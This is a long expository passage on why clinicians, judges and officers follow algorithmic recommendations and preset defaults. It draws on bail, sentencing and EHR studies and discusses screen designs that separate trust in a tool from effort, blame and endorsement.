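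The case is still far from trial. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Magistrate Judge Elkins (2026) gave the families until December 31, 2026, to ask for class action status and set an approximate trial-ready date of December 6, 2027. In August, UnitedHealth tried to add a defense based on a doctrine that limits lawsuits over prices filed with regulators. The families argue in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave* (2026) that the company raised it too late.

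Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a similar suit, according to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, traces the algorithm's often-quoted "90% error rate" to the families' complaint, which alleges that about 90 percent of appealed denials were overturned and that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the 90 percent figure is a poor guide to how often the other denials were wrong.

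### Lung specialists and the option to do nothing

The judges and case managers faced institutional pressure, so a survey experiment with doctors comes closer to testing the psychological explanation, though it involved no algorithm. Aberegg and colleagues mailed hypothetical cases to 500 lung specialists for *Omission bias and decision making in pulmonary and critical care medicine* (2005), and 125 replied. Each specialist received one of two versions of the cases, which had the same medical facts but different starting points.

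In one case, specialists had to choose between sending home a patient with a low probability of a blood clot in the lung and doing tests. When tests were already under way, 71 percent chose testing, compared with 53 percent when no tests had been started. In a case of septic shock, 50 percent chose the worse treatment when they could do so by leaving things as they were, compared with 29 percent when they could not. A third case, about tube feeding, showed no clear difference (54 and 50 percent).

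Effort can't explain much of this, because ticking one answer on a questionnaire takes as long as ticking another. Implied endorsement might explain some of it, since a doctor may assume that a colleague had a good reason for ordering the tests. The evidence is fairly weak, because only a quarter of the specialists replied and the difference in the blood clot case barely reached statistical significance.

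In an earlier summary, *Omission Bias Influences the Medical Decisions of Pulmonary Specialists*, Aberegg and Terry (2004) report that the effect of the starting point disappeared once they accounted for whether a choice required action. This suggests that the specialists were reluctant to act, and not simply attached to the existing plan. Both versions of the tube feeding case offered a choice between acting and doing nothing, and only the starting point differed.

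Psychologists call this reluctance omission bias, the tendency to mind harm less when it comes from doing nothing. It is easy to confuse with reference dependence because both favor leaving an opt-out order in place. For example, a doctor who cancels a palliative care consultation both acts and goes against the recommendation. But if an alert recommends a test that the system has not ordered, omission bias favors ignoring the alert, while reference dependence favors ordering the test. Comparing the two situations could show which tendency is stronger.

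There is little direct evidence that clinicians bear this extra loss when they use decision support. McLaughlin and Spiess don't test their theory on data of their own, but they cite experiments in which people followed an algorithm more often if they saw its advice before making a provisional judgment. Their model also predicts that people with less experience or information will depend more on recommendations, and they cite similar patterns in child abuse screening and liver cancer diagnosis. But less experienced doctors also have better reason to trust the tool, so they could rely on it more even without the extra loss.

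A trial could test for fear of blame by giving two groups of doctors the same recommendation and letting both override it with one click. The hospital would keep overrides in the patient's record for the first group and delete them for the second. If the second group overrode the recommendation more often, neither effort nor trust in the tool's accuracy could explain the difference.

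## Separating the default from trust in the tool

Deleting the record of overrides would test whether people comply for fear of blame, because nothing else on the screen would change. Researchers can test the other causes of compliance in the same way. The table shows what should happen to adherence if only one cause were at work.

| What changes | Trust in accuracy | Effort | Implied endorsement | Reference dependence |
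|---|---|---|---|---|
| A recommendation joins an estimate that users already see | No change | No change if overriding takes no longer | Rises | Rises |
| Overriding takes longer | No change | Rises | No change | No change |
| The estimates become less accurate | Falls once users notice | Little change unless errors become common enough to make checking worthwhile | No change | No change |
| Users learn that someone else set the default | No change | No change | Depends on the new setter's reputation | No change |

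Of the four tests, the accuracy test separates the default from trust least clearly. If adherence falls after a tool gets worse, users may have lost trust in it, or they may now find checking worth the effort. If adherence doesn't change, the result is easier to interpret, because trust in accuracy can't explain why people keep following a tool they know has got worse.

Beck and colleagues ran two of these tests. Workers rejected the AI's figures less often when they had to supply the right figure, but starting them on three wrong figures instead of three right ones made no visible difference. The card game with red and black presets was the last test, since it changed how setters earned money but kept their hints equally accurate.

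Effort is harder to isolate when the extra work also makes people think. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) tested whether having students write justifications reduces their uncritical acceptance of AI writing suggestions. Writing a justification takes time, but it also makes students evaluate the suggestion and may lead them to suspect that some suggestions are bad. Students who had to write justifications did not accept fewer sound suggestions, so they had not simply become suspicious of everything. *Think Before You Accept* proposes adding a group that writes something equally long without evaluating anything, which would hold the time constant.

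These tests also need a better measure than adherence, because adherence includes every case where the professional would have made the same choice anyway. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) define reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI when it disagrees with her own judgment. They separate the harm of following it too often or too rarely from the harm of following it in the wrong cases.

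Suppose a doctor and a tool disagree about 100 patients, and one of them is right each time. Judging from signs in the chart, the tool is 90 percent likely to be right for 50 of the patients and 30 percent likely for the other 50. The doctor does best by following the tool for the first 50 and her own judgment for the rest, which gives the right answer for 80 patients on average (45 plus 35).

If the doctor follows the tool for 80 patients regardless of the signs, she is right about 56. Someone who followed it 80 times but chose those cases as well as possible would be right about 68. So the doctor loses 12 right answers by following the tool too often and another 12 by not telling the cases apart. The calculation doesn't show why she follows it so often. She may overrate it or find overriding it a nuisance.

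If a study of defaults records the doctor's own judgment first, a pre-ticked box may sway her less because she has already committed to an answer. Randomly assigning doctors to different screens avoids this problem.

### Adding a recommendation to a score judges already had

A June 2011 change in Kentucky's bail law came close to the first test in the table. Within 24 hours of a defendant's booking into jail, a court officer described the case to a judge by phone. The judge decided in a few minutes whether to require money for release.

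The officer could also tell the judge the defendant's risk level, which came from a 12-question checklist for predicting whether a defendant would miss court or be rearrested. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces the checklist. For example, a new charge while another case was pending added 7 points, and a prior felony conviction added 1. Totals of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. Judges heard the level but not the number of points.

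The new law recommended "lenient bail", meaning release without a money requirement, for everyone at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and left the checklist unchanged. Judges who disagreed had to give a reason, but a couple of words such as "flight risk" were enough. If recommendations influenced judges only through the predictions they convey, this one should have had no effect on judges who already knew the risk level.

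The cut-off was a policy choice. About 90 percent of cases were at low or moderate risk, but judges had been granting lenient bail in only 32 percent. Albright calculates that recommending lenient bail for scores below 4, instead of below 14, would have matched what judges were already doing.

Albright's April 2025 analysis covers about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. It leaves out offenses for which the same law directed police to issue a citation instead of making an arrest, because that rule changed which defendants came before a judge.

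The first design, called differences-in-differences, compares the change for low- and moderate-risk defendants with the change for high-risk defendants, who received no recommendation. Lenient bail rose by 15 percentage points in the first group relative to the second, an increase of about 50 percent from a starting rate of 31 percent. A general move toward leniency would have raised the rate for high-risk defendants too, but that rate hardly changed.

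The second design, called differences-in-discontinuities, looks only at defendants near the cut-off. After the law took effect, judges granted lenient bail 12.7 percentage points more often to defendants just below 14 points than to those just above. The recommendation can't explain this whole gap, because defendants just below the cut-off were also labeled "moderate" instead of "high", and fewer of them had felony convictions. But those differences existed before the law too, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting the old gap from the new one leaves 6.2 percentage points. Defendants with 14 points received lenient bail 16 percent of the time, so this is an increase of about 40 percent.

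### How many judges already used the scores

The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. Some judges may therefore have started hearing the levels and the recommendations at the same time. If so, the estimates from both designs would include the effect of the levels in the effect of the recommendations.

Albright estimated how often judges had used the risk levels before the law by comparing defendants just on either side of the boundary between low and moderate risk. The two groups had different labels but always the same recommendation. Being just on the low side raised the chance of lenient bail by 7.9 percentage points before the law and 9.9 after it. If judges considered the level in every case after the law, the ratio of these figures implies that they had considered it in about 80 percent of cases before.

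The 6.2 points therefore include the effect of the label in the remaining 20 percent of cases. If R is the effect of the recommendation and L is the effect of being labeled moderate instead of high, both in percentage points, then

R = 6.2 − 0.20 × L

L can't be more than 8.1, because 80 percent of it has to fit within the 6.5-point gap that existed before the law. R must then lie between 4.6 and 6.2 points, which means that the recommendation increased lenient bail by 30 to 40 percent for these marginal cases. (The 50 percent increase covers all low- and moderate-risk defendants, so the two percentages can't be divided to find the recommendation's share.)

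This range is less certain than it looks. The calculation assumes the 80 percent is exact, but Albright had less than three months of data from before the law, and the difference between 7.9 and 9.9 was not statistically significant. If judges had used the levels in only half of cases, the same calculation would put the lower limit at about zero.

In a second check that doesn't depend on the 80 percent, Albright looked at defendants charged with misdemeanors who had no points, who made up 7 percent of cases. A judge could tell from the phone call that they were low risk, and so would learn almost nothing from the label. Even so, lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 percent. This is the more convincing evidence that the recommendation itself mattered, though it still relies on high-risk defendants as the comparison group.

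### Blame, not a preset

Albright attributes the result to reduced liability. In the model, a judge who requires money bail risks keeping someone in jail needlessly, while a judge who doesn't risks blame if the defendant misses court or commits a crime. A lenient recommendation shifts some of that blame to the legislature.

Suppose a defendant has a 50 percent chance of staying in jail if the judge requires money, and she would face 1 unit of criticism or regret if he stays there. If she releases him without requiring money and he gets into trouble, she would face 4 units of blame. She therefore requires money when 4 times the risk of trouble exceeds 0.5, or when the risk is above 12.5 percent. If the recommendation halves the blame to 2 units, her threshold rises to 25 percent. A defendant with a 20 percent risk now gets lenient bail, although nobody has changed their estimate of that risk.

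McLaughlin and Spiess's model includes an extra loss for errors made against a recommendation. That loss would probably matter less in Kentucky, because few people blame a judge for jailing a harmless defendant. Judges need protection more when a defendant they released gets into trouble.

No software preselected lenient bail for these judges. Stevenson and Doleac (2018), who also studied the law, call release its "presumptive default", but a judge still had to make a decision in every case. The Kentucky study therefore measures the effect of adding a recommendation and can't show how much preselecting the recommended option would add to that effect.

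The evidence also fits explanations other than liability. Judges may have taken the law as showing how lenient the state wanted them to be, which would be a form of endorsement. Giving a reason also took some effort, if only a few words. In a summary of the paper, Albright describes the recommendations more broadly as changing the cost of certain decisions, and the data support that wording better than liability in particular. Albright does cite reports of New York judges saying in court that they had released people only because the law forced them to.

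### Immigration officers and miscalculated sentences

Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, studied a tool that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement used, which could recommend detaining a person, releasing them or referring the case to a supervisor. In 2017 the agency changed the tool so that it never recommended release. Releases fell from around 10 percent of decisions to around 5 percent.

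The drop is large, but Albright points out that the tool's predictions changed at the same time, so officers may have been responding to different risk estimates. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release against the tool's advice. An officer who expects her supervisor to reverse a release has little reason to order one, whatever she thinks of the tool.

Hausman also found that officers followed the tool's detention recommendations only slightly less often after the change. Releases had been so rare that halving them barely changed the overall pattern of decisions. A manager who watched only the adherence rate could easily have missed the drop in releases.

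Mistakes in calculating a recommendation offer another way to separate it from the facts of a case. Maryland's advisory guidelines recommend a sentence based on a worksheet, and people sometimes fill it in incorrectly. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012), in *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion*, identified cases in which the recommended sentence didn't match the recorded facts. Suppose two defendants have the same record and committed the same crime, but a worksheet error raises the recommendation for one of them from three years to four. If judges looked only at the facts, both defendants would get the same sentence on average.

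The recommendations did affect sentences for drug and violent crimes. In violent cases, judges readily followed recommendations that were mistakenly low but discounted those that were mistakenly high. Judges did not show this difference for property and drug offenses, which are simpler and more common.

A judge might follow a wrong recommendation because she trusts the person who calculated it, so the errors alone don't show whether trust or something else was the cause. The judges' uneven response to errors in violent cases is more informative, because judges who simply trusted the worksheet would have followed errors in both directions. These judges may instead have welcomed official cover for a shorter sentence, as Albright's theory suggests, or already thought the guidelines too harsh.

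The errors had little effect on how long people spent in prison, because parole boards offset much of what remained of the guidelines' influence.

### More lenient bail, but few extra releases

Stevenson and Doleac found a much smaller effect of the Kentucky law. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial rose from 63 to 67 percent, although it would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the recommendation. Within a couple of years, the share was lower than before the law. The median judge granted release without money bail to only 37 percent of these defendants, and so overrode the recommendation about two-thirds of the time.

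These findings conflict less with Albright's than they seem to. Albright counted the defendants whom judges excused from money bail, while Stevenson and Doleac counted those who got out of jail, and many people get out by paying bail. Suppose that, out of 100 defendants, 15 more were excused from money bail and 4 more got out of jail. About 11 of the 15 would have got out anyway, so the law mainly saved them money. This comparison is rough because the two studies cover different cases and years. The Intercept (2020) reports that the share of people released without posting bail rose by 13 points in the law's first months, which is close to Albright's figure.

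The citation rule may also have hidden some of the effect on releases. If police stopped arresting people for many minor offenses, those they still arrested would have been harder cases on average.

Even so, the recommendation had limited influence. Adding Albright's 15 percentage points to the starting rate of 31 percent gives about 46 percent, so judges still required money from more than half of the defendants who should have been released without it under the law.

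Virginia's judges responded even less. The state adopted a tool statewide in 2002 to identify nonviolent offenders who could safely avoid incarceration or serve a shorter jail term instead of prison. Following its advice could have raised the diversion rate by up to 25 percent, but the rate fell from 34 to 33 percent. Individual judges diverted from about 20 to almost 70 percent of low-risk offenders.

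Stevenson and Doleac attribute much of this resistance to judges' fear of voters. They contrast the two states with New Jersey, where jail populations fell sharply after a reform that included risk assessment. Governors who supported the reform appointed the judges there. New Jersey changed much else about bail at the same time, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### When following the tool is the better choice

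A judge who follows a recommendation to save time may still make a better decision than one who thinks hard and overrides it. Angelova and colleagues compared each bail judge in a large mid-Atlantic city with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants. Matching the release rates removes differences in leniency, so the comparison measures only who chose better.

The comparison is hard to make because nobody sees how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released. But the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. The behavior of people released by lenient judges therefore helps show what would have happened if strict judges had released more people.

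On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct before trial by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. Nearly 70 percent of the judges would have done better by choosing at random which recommendations to override. But 10 percent did better than the algorithm, so requiring all judges to follow it would waste what those judges know.

The better judges had about as much experience as the others but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The worse judges gave too much weight to weak signs of risk, such as an out-of-state address. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offense while on release. In a survey, they attached more importance to race and less to mental health, drug use and the defendant's finances than the better judges did.

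High adherence is evidence of over-adherence only if the professional had a better basis for the decision than the recommendation. Good results don't show that trust caused the adherence, because adherence can rise for other reasons, as Angelova and colleagues found among judges facing re-election.

The most direct evidence that trust matters comes from the experiment by Beck and colleagues, where attitudes toward AI were the strongest predictor of workers' performance. The researchers assigned the extra work at random but could only measure attitudes, so the result doesn't show that trust mattered more than effort. Workers who are skeptical of AI may also be more careful readers in general.

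### What the average default effect can and can't explain

Researchers can also look for causes by comparing many experiments to see which features go with larger effects. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 comparisons of opt-in and opt-out choices, with 73,675 participants. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations, with a plausible range of 0.53 to 0.83. Where people made a yes-or-no choice, the default changed the result by an average of 27 percentage points. The effect was positive and statistically significant in 46 comparisons, unclear in 10, and reversed in two.

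Two trained coders then rated how strongly each study's design was likely to trigger endorsement, ease and endowment (the sense that the default is the existing state of affairs). Each extra point on the endorsement scale, which ran from 0 to 2, was associated with an effect 0.32 standard deviations larger. Studies rated as triggering endowment had effects 0.31 standard deviations larger, while ease made no detectable difference.

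Effort may still matter. Jachimowicz and colleagues point out that researchers seldom varied the difficulty of opting out, so the comparison was unlikely to detect an effect. The difficulty varies much more among real policies. Chile, for example, once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box and later required a notarized statement.

The other two results are also tentative. The coders inferred what participants thought from descriptions of the experiments, and the endowment result was not statistically significant in an alternative analysis. Even with these ratings included, most of the variation between studies remained unexplained. Jachimowicz and colleagues recommend experiments that vary who set the default, which would test endorsement much more directly.

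Jachimowicz and colleagues found no sign that the average was too high because weak results went unpublished. Their check suggested that, if anything, studies with larger effects were missing, and adding eight hypothetical studies to fill the gap raised the average to 0.80. They warn that such checks are unreliable when results vary as much as these do.

Later work casts doubt on how well nudges work in general. A 2022 meta-analysis of more than 200 papers, by Mertens and colleagues, estimated an average effect size of 0.43. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalyzed the data and lowered the estimate to 0.04. For nudges that change the structure of a choice, which include defaults and other techniques, the estimate fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with a plausible range of 0 to 0.43. The data therefore can't show whether these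 nudges have a moderate effect on average or none.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) argues that the near-zero average depends on the statistical models' assumption that true effects follow a symmetric bell curve. Since 91 percent of the reported effects are positive, a curve centered near zero implies that many negative results went unpublished. But most nudges might have small positive effects and a few might have large ones, which would produce a similar pattern even if few or no results were missing. The data alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Using only the positive results and dropping the bell-curve assumption, Replication Index estimates an average effect of 0.37, with a plausible range of 0.14 to 0.60.

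Researchers can also distort the record by adjusting an analysis until the result is statistically significant, a practice known as p-hacking. *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?* (2026) estimates that p-hacking offset about 54 percent of the bias from selective publication in the nudge studies. P-hacking can reduce this bias by getting small effects published that otherwise would not have been.

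The research methods blog Data Colada argues that combining such different studies makes the average meaningless. One of the studies in the nudge data found that cafeteria customers ate more when they were served larger portions, which has little relevance to order screens. Publication bias may also have inflated the 0.68 for defaults, but the results for nudges don't provide a corrected figure for defaults alone. A single well-run case, such as the platelet test that clinicians stopped ordering once it was no longer ticked by default, doesn't depend on these averages.

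### The share that can be stated

Albright's figures allow a rough estimate of how much the recommendation itself affected bail judges in Kentucky. After the law, defendants just below the cut-off received lenient bail 12.7 percentage points more often than those just above it. The recommendation accounts for 4.6 to 6.2 of those points, or about a third to a half. The risk label and differences in criminal records account for the rest. This estimate separates the effect of a recommendation from that of a prediction, so it doesn't measure the effect of preselection, and it applies only to borderline cases.

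Trust in a prediction cannot explain any of the effect of a fixed preset, such as the 12 opioid doses that surgeons accepted without noticing the change. When a learned model chooses the default, no study yet supports an estimate of how much of clinicians' compliance comes from trust in the model's accuracy.

The missing experiment would randomize clinicians to several versions of the same screen, each adding one feature. In the pneumonia example, 60 of 100 patients would have received ceftriaxone without the tool, and 85 received it with the tool. The table shows how a trial might divide the 25 extra prescriptions. The numbers are invented.

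| Version of the order page | Patients who get ceftriaxone | Added by the new feature |
|---|---|---|
| No estimate | 60 | |
| The model's risk estimate appears | 67 | 7 |
| The page also recommends ceftriaxone | 73 | 6 |
| Ceftriaxone is preselected, but keeping it and changing it each take one click | 78 | 5 |
| Changing it requires searching a menu and entering a dose | 85 | 7 |

With these results, 7 of the 25 extra prescriptions would come from the information in the estimate, and 7 from effort. The 6 from the recommendation would need further testing, because doctors might follow it out of respect for the committee behind it or fear of blame. Naming a different source on some screens, or keeping no record of overrides, would help separate these reasons.

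The order in which the trial adds features could also affect how much of the change in prescriptions is attributed to each one. A tick might change more prescriptions when doctors see no estimate, so the trial should include a version with a tick and no estimate.

Such a trial is feasible. Detecting a 5-percentage-point difference between two versions would take roughly 1,500 patients per version, and more if the same doctors treated many of them. The opioid trial in the Bronx included over 20,000 patients. But INSPIRE, mPROVEN and the 48-hospital palliative care trial each lack at least one of the versions needed.

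Testing whether adherence follows accuracy is harder, because a hospital can't knowingly give some doctors worse estimates for real patients. Researchers could instead give doctors past cases on the same screens, plant errors in 5 percent of the recommendations for one group and 20 percent for another, and tell each group its error rate. If adherence depended on accuracy, the second group would override more often. If both groups accepted the same share of recommendations when changing one took a menu search, but different shares when it took one click, the effort of searching would be the likely reason.

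## When the default is wrong, and what can be changed

Hospital staff report some of the wrong presets that reach patients. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority (2013), a state agency that collects such reports, analyzed 324 reports involving default values in health records. These included 200 wrong-time errors, 71 wrong doses and 28 problems with orders that stop automatically.

Nearly all of these errors were harmless, but four caused temporary harm. One patient received too much of a muscle relaxant because someone accepted the preset dose. Another got an extra dose of morphine because the preset time came too soon after the previous dose. A third patient's temperature spiked after an automatic stop canceled an antibiotic. In the fourth case, the nurses assumed that respiratory therapists were giving a drug because the order carried the preset note "per respiratory therapy". The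 therapists weren't giving it, and the patient's sodium kept rising.

The analysts could trace the source of the wrong value in 168 reports. In 128 of them, someone had failed to change a default. In 19, the system had overwritten what the user entered, and in 16 it had filled in fields that the user left blank. More careful checking might have prevented many of the 128 errors, but a doctor who has typed the right dose has little reason to check whether the system replaced it. Nine reports described a default that no longer matched practice.

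These figures show how presets go wrong but not how often. According to I Advance Senior Care's *EHR default values could lead to medication errors*, the analysts started with 1,249 reports from 2004 to 2013, picked out those containing the word "default" and kept the ones that concerned a preset. This search would have missed a report in which a nurse wrote only that the computer had the wrong time. Staff also can't report errors that nobody noticed. The reports may therefore overrepresent errors that someone caught early, which would help explain why so few did harm.

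A standard dose is especially likely to be wrong when a doctor is recording what a patient already takes. In *The impact of computerised physician order entry and clinical decision support*, one physician estimated that 30 to 40 percent of pharmacists' review notes concerned doses that differed from the system's standard dose. Staff found these mismatches a particular problem on admission wards. For example, if a patient takes 40 mg of a statin at home and the standard dose is 20 mg, a doctor who picks the drug from the list halves the dose unless she changes the number.

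A wrong value can also pass from one part of the record to another. In *Medication Errors Attributed to Health Information Technology*, Lawes and Grissinger (2017) studied 889 medication errors that Pennsylvania facilities linked to their software in the first half of 2016. In one case, a patient's list of home medicines showed 810 aspirin tablets a day. A physician reordered the entry unchanged, creating an order for 65,610 mg, and dismissed the maximum-dose warnings. A pharmacist caught the error, and the physician corrected the dose to 81 mg. Only eight of the 889 errors harmed a patient, and Lawes and Grissinger don't say how many involved a default.

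HSSIB, which investigates safety problems in England's health service, describes a much more serious case involving a four-year-old girl who needed 1,520 units of a blood thinner twice a day. Her hospital had recently extended its prescribing software from the adult wards to the children's department. The doctor picked an adult strength from a "quick list", and the system filled in the dose information. The doctor then had to replace it with the girl's dose but didn't do so correctly, and the prescription went through at 15,000 units. She received five doses, which contributed to bleeding around her brain.

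### Presets that wake patients

Some defaults cause smaller harms that few people would report as errors. Hospital orders often default to fixed intervals around the clock, so nurses wake patients for drugs and checks that could wait until morning. In October 2021, the University of Rochester Medical Center and an affiliated community hospital changed the default for heparin, which prevents blood clots, from every eight hours to three times a day. The share of orders using the new schedule immediately rose 72 percentage points at the medical center and 89 points at the affiliate.

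Pharmacists also began asking doctors to change the schedules of all noncritical eight-hourly drugs, but across all drugs the share rose by only 4 to 6 percentage points, so the new preset probably explains most of the change for heparin.

Patients gained less sleep than one would expect from the orders. The share of heparin doses that nurses gave overnight fell by only 10 percentage points at the medical center and 18 at the affiliate. Orders for "three times a day" had preset hours, with the last dose due at 11 p.m. at the medical center and 8 p.m. at the affiliate. The medical center had turned down a proposal to use the affiliate's hours because of concerns about nurses' shift changes.

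The hospitals also removed an "every shift" button from orders for routine checks. The screen didn't show the times, so doctors hadn't realized that the button scheduled a check every eight hours, day and night.

### One wrong preset, many patients

If doctors enter the dose of a drug themselves for each of 1,000 patients and get 2 percent of the doses wrong, about 20 patients receive a wrong dose. The total would rarely be below 11 or above 29, and some of the wrong doses would be too high and others too low.

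Now suppose the order opens with a preset dose. The committee had a 1 in 40 chance of choosing a dose that is wrong for all of these patients, and doctors leave a wrong preset unchanged 80 percent of the time. If they make no other mistakes, the average is still 20 errors per 1,000 patients. But if 40 hospitals with 1,000 patients each chose their own presets, on average 39 would have no errors and one would repeat the same error 800 times. If all 40 used one vendor's preset, there would be a 1 in 40 chance of 32,000 errors.

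A second check also catches fewer errors when both people see the same preset. If two people work out a dose separately and each is wrong 2 percent of the time, they are both wrong for only 1 patient in 2,500. But suppose a hospital's preset is wrong for 1,000 patients, and the doctor accepts it 80 percent of the time. If a pharmacist reviewing those orders on the same screen also lets 80 percent of them through, 640 patients still get the wrong dose.

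A single edit to a preset stops all the identical errors it causes. These errors can also be easier to find, because comparing one preset with current guidelines takes less time than searching 1,000 charts for 20 unrelated mistakes. But someone has to make the comparison. If nearly every patient gets the same dose, that dose looks normal, and the hospital has few patients on other doses for comparison.

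### Leaving the choice open

A hospital doesn't know in advance which of its presets are wrong, so it may want screens that make clinicians less likely to accept a wrong value. With active choice, where nothing is preselected, accepting a recommendation takes no less work than choosing something else, and no tick implies endorsement. Relias Media's *Default values in electronic health records pose patient safety and liability risks* quotes the view that order sets generally should not open with every medication ticked.

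But active choice doesn't ensure that people think about their answers. In the student experiment reported in *Think Before You Accept*, an AI suggested eight changes to each student's draft research proposal, four of them deliberately flawed. When students could accept all eight at once, 32 percent did. When they had to accept or reject each suggestion separately, 31 percent still accepted all eight, and half of those students took 53 seconds or less, under 7 seconds per suggestion.

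Requiring an active choice also takes time on every order, including the many for which the preset would have been right. Leaving boxes unticked without requiring an answer is quicker but leads to omissions, as it did among the medical residents who started with nothing ticked.

A hospital could instead remove the preset only for patients who are likely to need something else. In the painkiller trial by Bongiovanni and colleagues, the pre-ticked box led to about 70 extra orders for NSAIDs per 1,000 hospital encounters. About 15 of those went to patients with a recorded reason to avoid the drugs. If the box had opened unticked for those patients, the hospitals could have avoided roughly a fifth of the extra orders and kept the rest.

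This is only as reliable as the patient's records. If nobody has recorded a patient's kidney disease, the box will still be ticked by default. Doctors may be less likely to question the tick, because they have learned to expect the system to remove it when a drug is unsafe.

### Asking for a judgment or a reason

Software can also ask professionals for their own answer before showing its recommendation. This gives them a starting point other than the recommendation and lets the hospital see later what they would have done alone. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) used this format with 455 people making personal finance decisions with an AI adviser. After the advice appeared, each person's first answer was already filled in, so their own answer was the default and switching to the AI's answer took an extra click.

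The drawback of answering first is that people may stick with their own answer when they shouldn't. In the later rounds, participants who considered themselves skilled with money and always received advice switched from a poor first choice to the AI's good one only 41 percent of the time. All the participants answered first, so the experiment can't show how much of this reluctance came from the format. A doctor would also have to work through every case before getting any help, which defeats the purpose of a tool meant to save time.

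The antibiotic prompts and the Home Office's immigration tool require a reason for only one of the two choices. *Think Before You Accept* tested a requirement to justify acceptances as well as rejections, so that neither was the easier choice.

Students who had to give reasons accepted 41 percent of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65 percent among those who only had to choose. On average, that was about one fewer of the four flawed suggestions per student. Those who gave reasons also accepted slightly more of the sound suggestions, 86 percent compared with 81 percent.

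The improvement took extra time. Among students who didn't accept every suggestion, the median time spent deciding rose from about 2 minutes to 5, or roughly 22 extra seconds per suggestion. At that rate, a doctor who signs 100 orders a day would spend more than half an hour giving reasons, so a hospital would have to limit the requirement to its riskiest orders.

The students' reasons often explained little. They accepted flawed suggestions with comments such as "it's reasonable" or "worth adding", and some rejected all four with the same phrase, "Not really necessary". Those who rejected a faulty interpretation of results usually identified the mistake, but many who rejected an irrelevant source of data said only that they didn't need it. A hospital therefore couldn't treat a written reason as proof that someone had checked the order, although having to write one seems to have made some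 students look at the suggestions again.

### Showing where a value came from

A default implies endorsement, and users can judge that endorsement more easily if the screen shows who set the default, when and on what evidence. The Michigan opioid preset could have carried a label such as "12 doses, set in October 2020 from patients' reports of what they took". Many of the surgeons became more supportive when an interviewer gave them this information, but that doesn't show that a label would change their prescriptions.

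A date on the label would help most with presets that have fallen behind current practice, which was the problem in nine of the Pennsylvania reports. However, someone would have to keep the label accurate. Citing an impressive but outdated source could make a wrong preset more persuasive than it would be without a label.

The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority also advises hospitals to consider whether users can easily tell their own entries from the system's. For example, system values could appear in a different color until someone confirms them. A doctor could then see that the system had overwritten an entry. The color would help less on a screen where the system had filled in almost everything.

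### Reviewing decisions, not counting overrides

Hospitals can easily count overrides, but the count doesn't show whether the changes improved the orders. Suppose a hospital takes 50 orders that doctors changed from the preset and 50 that they left alone, then asks specialists to judge the final orders without knowing which were changed. The specialists approve 45 of the changed orders and 35 of the unchanged ones. The doctors' changes were mostly sound, but the doctors also left 15 wrong presets in place. A review of overrides alone would have shown a 90 percent approval rate and missed those 15 errors.

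Such reviews could also reduce the fear of blame, because an override would no longer look like a mistake in itself. But they could increase that fear if managers used the results to rank individual doctors. Reviews also won't always justify more overrides. Most of the bail judges studied by Angelova and colleagues made worse decisions when they departed from the algorithm, so a review would have given their court a reason to encourage fewer. The main drawback is that reviews take up specialists' time, which a hospital can limit by reviewing a small random sample.

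### When software should keep quiet

A recommendation helps only if it leads to a better decision than the professional would have made without it. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) therefore models each recommendation's effect on the decision the person would make without one.

Suppose software is correct for 80 percent of patients in each of two groups. Doctors working alone are correct for 90 percent of the first group and 60 percent of the second. If they followed every recommendation, they would make 10 more mistakes per 100 patients in the first group and 20 fewer in the second. The software should therefore make recommendations only for the second group. A rule based on the software's confidence would treat the groups alike, because its confidence is 80 percent in both.

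To use this approach, a hospital has to know how doctors decide without a recommendation, and it stops learning this once they see one for every patient. It could keep learning by leaving the recommendation off for a small random share of patients, if that was safe.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommender*, ran an experiment that fits this reasoning. They had 140 people sort short news items into three categories, which people did with about 80 percent accuracy on their own. Some worked with an AI that was 90 percent accurate and others with one that was 65 percent accurate. The AI either recommended a category or only highlighted evidence for and against each one and pointed out the two most likely categories.

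With the better AI, people were more accurate when it made a recommendation than when they saw only the evidence. When the weaker AI was wrong, people were less likely to answer wrongly if they had seen only the evidence. Their overall accuracy with the weaker AI also tended to be higher without a recommendation, but that difference could have been chance. Each group had only a little over 20 people, and sorting news is much easier than most professional work.

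### What silence is worth

In McLaughlin and Spiess's earlier model, errors made by going against a recommendation carry an extra loss, which is another reason to withhold one. If the software makes no recommendation, the doctor can act on her own information without fear of that loss.

The earlier example of 512 patients who might collapse at home shows how much this could matter. Suppose the costs and the doctor's extra loss stay the same, but the software makes a recommendation only for patients whose signals are in the lowest or highest third.

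| What the software does | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Never makes a recommendation | 192 |
| Makes a recommendation for every patient | 100 |
| Stays silent about the middle third, and the doctor knows why | 66 |
| Stays silent about the middle third, but the doctor reads nothing into it | 87 |

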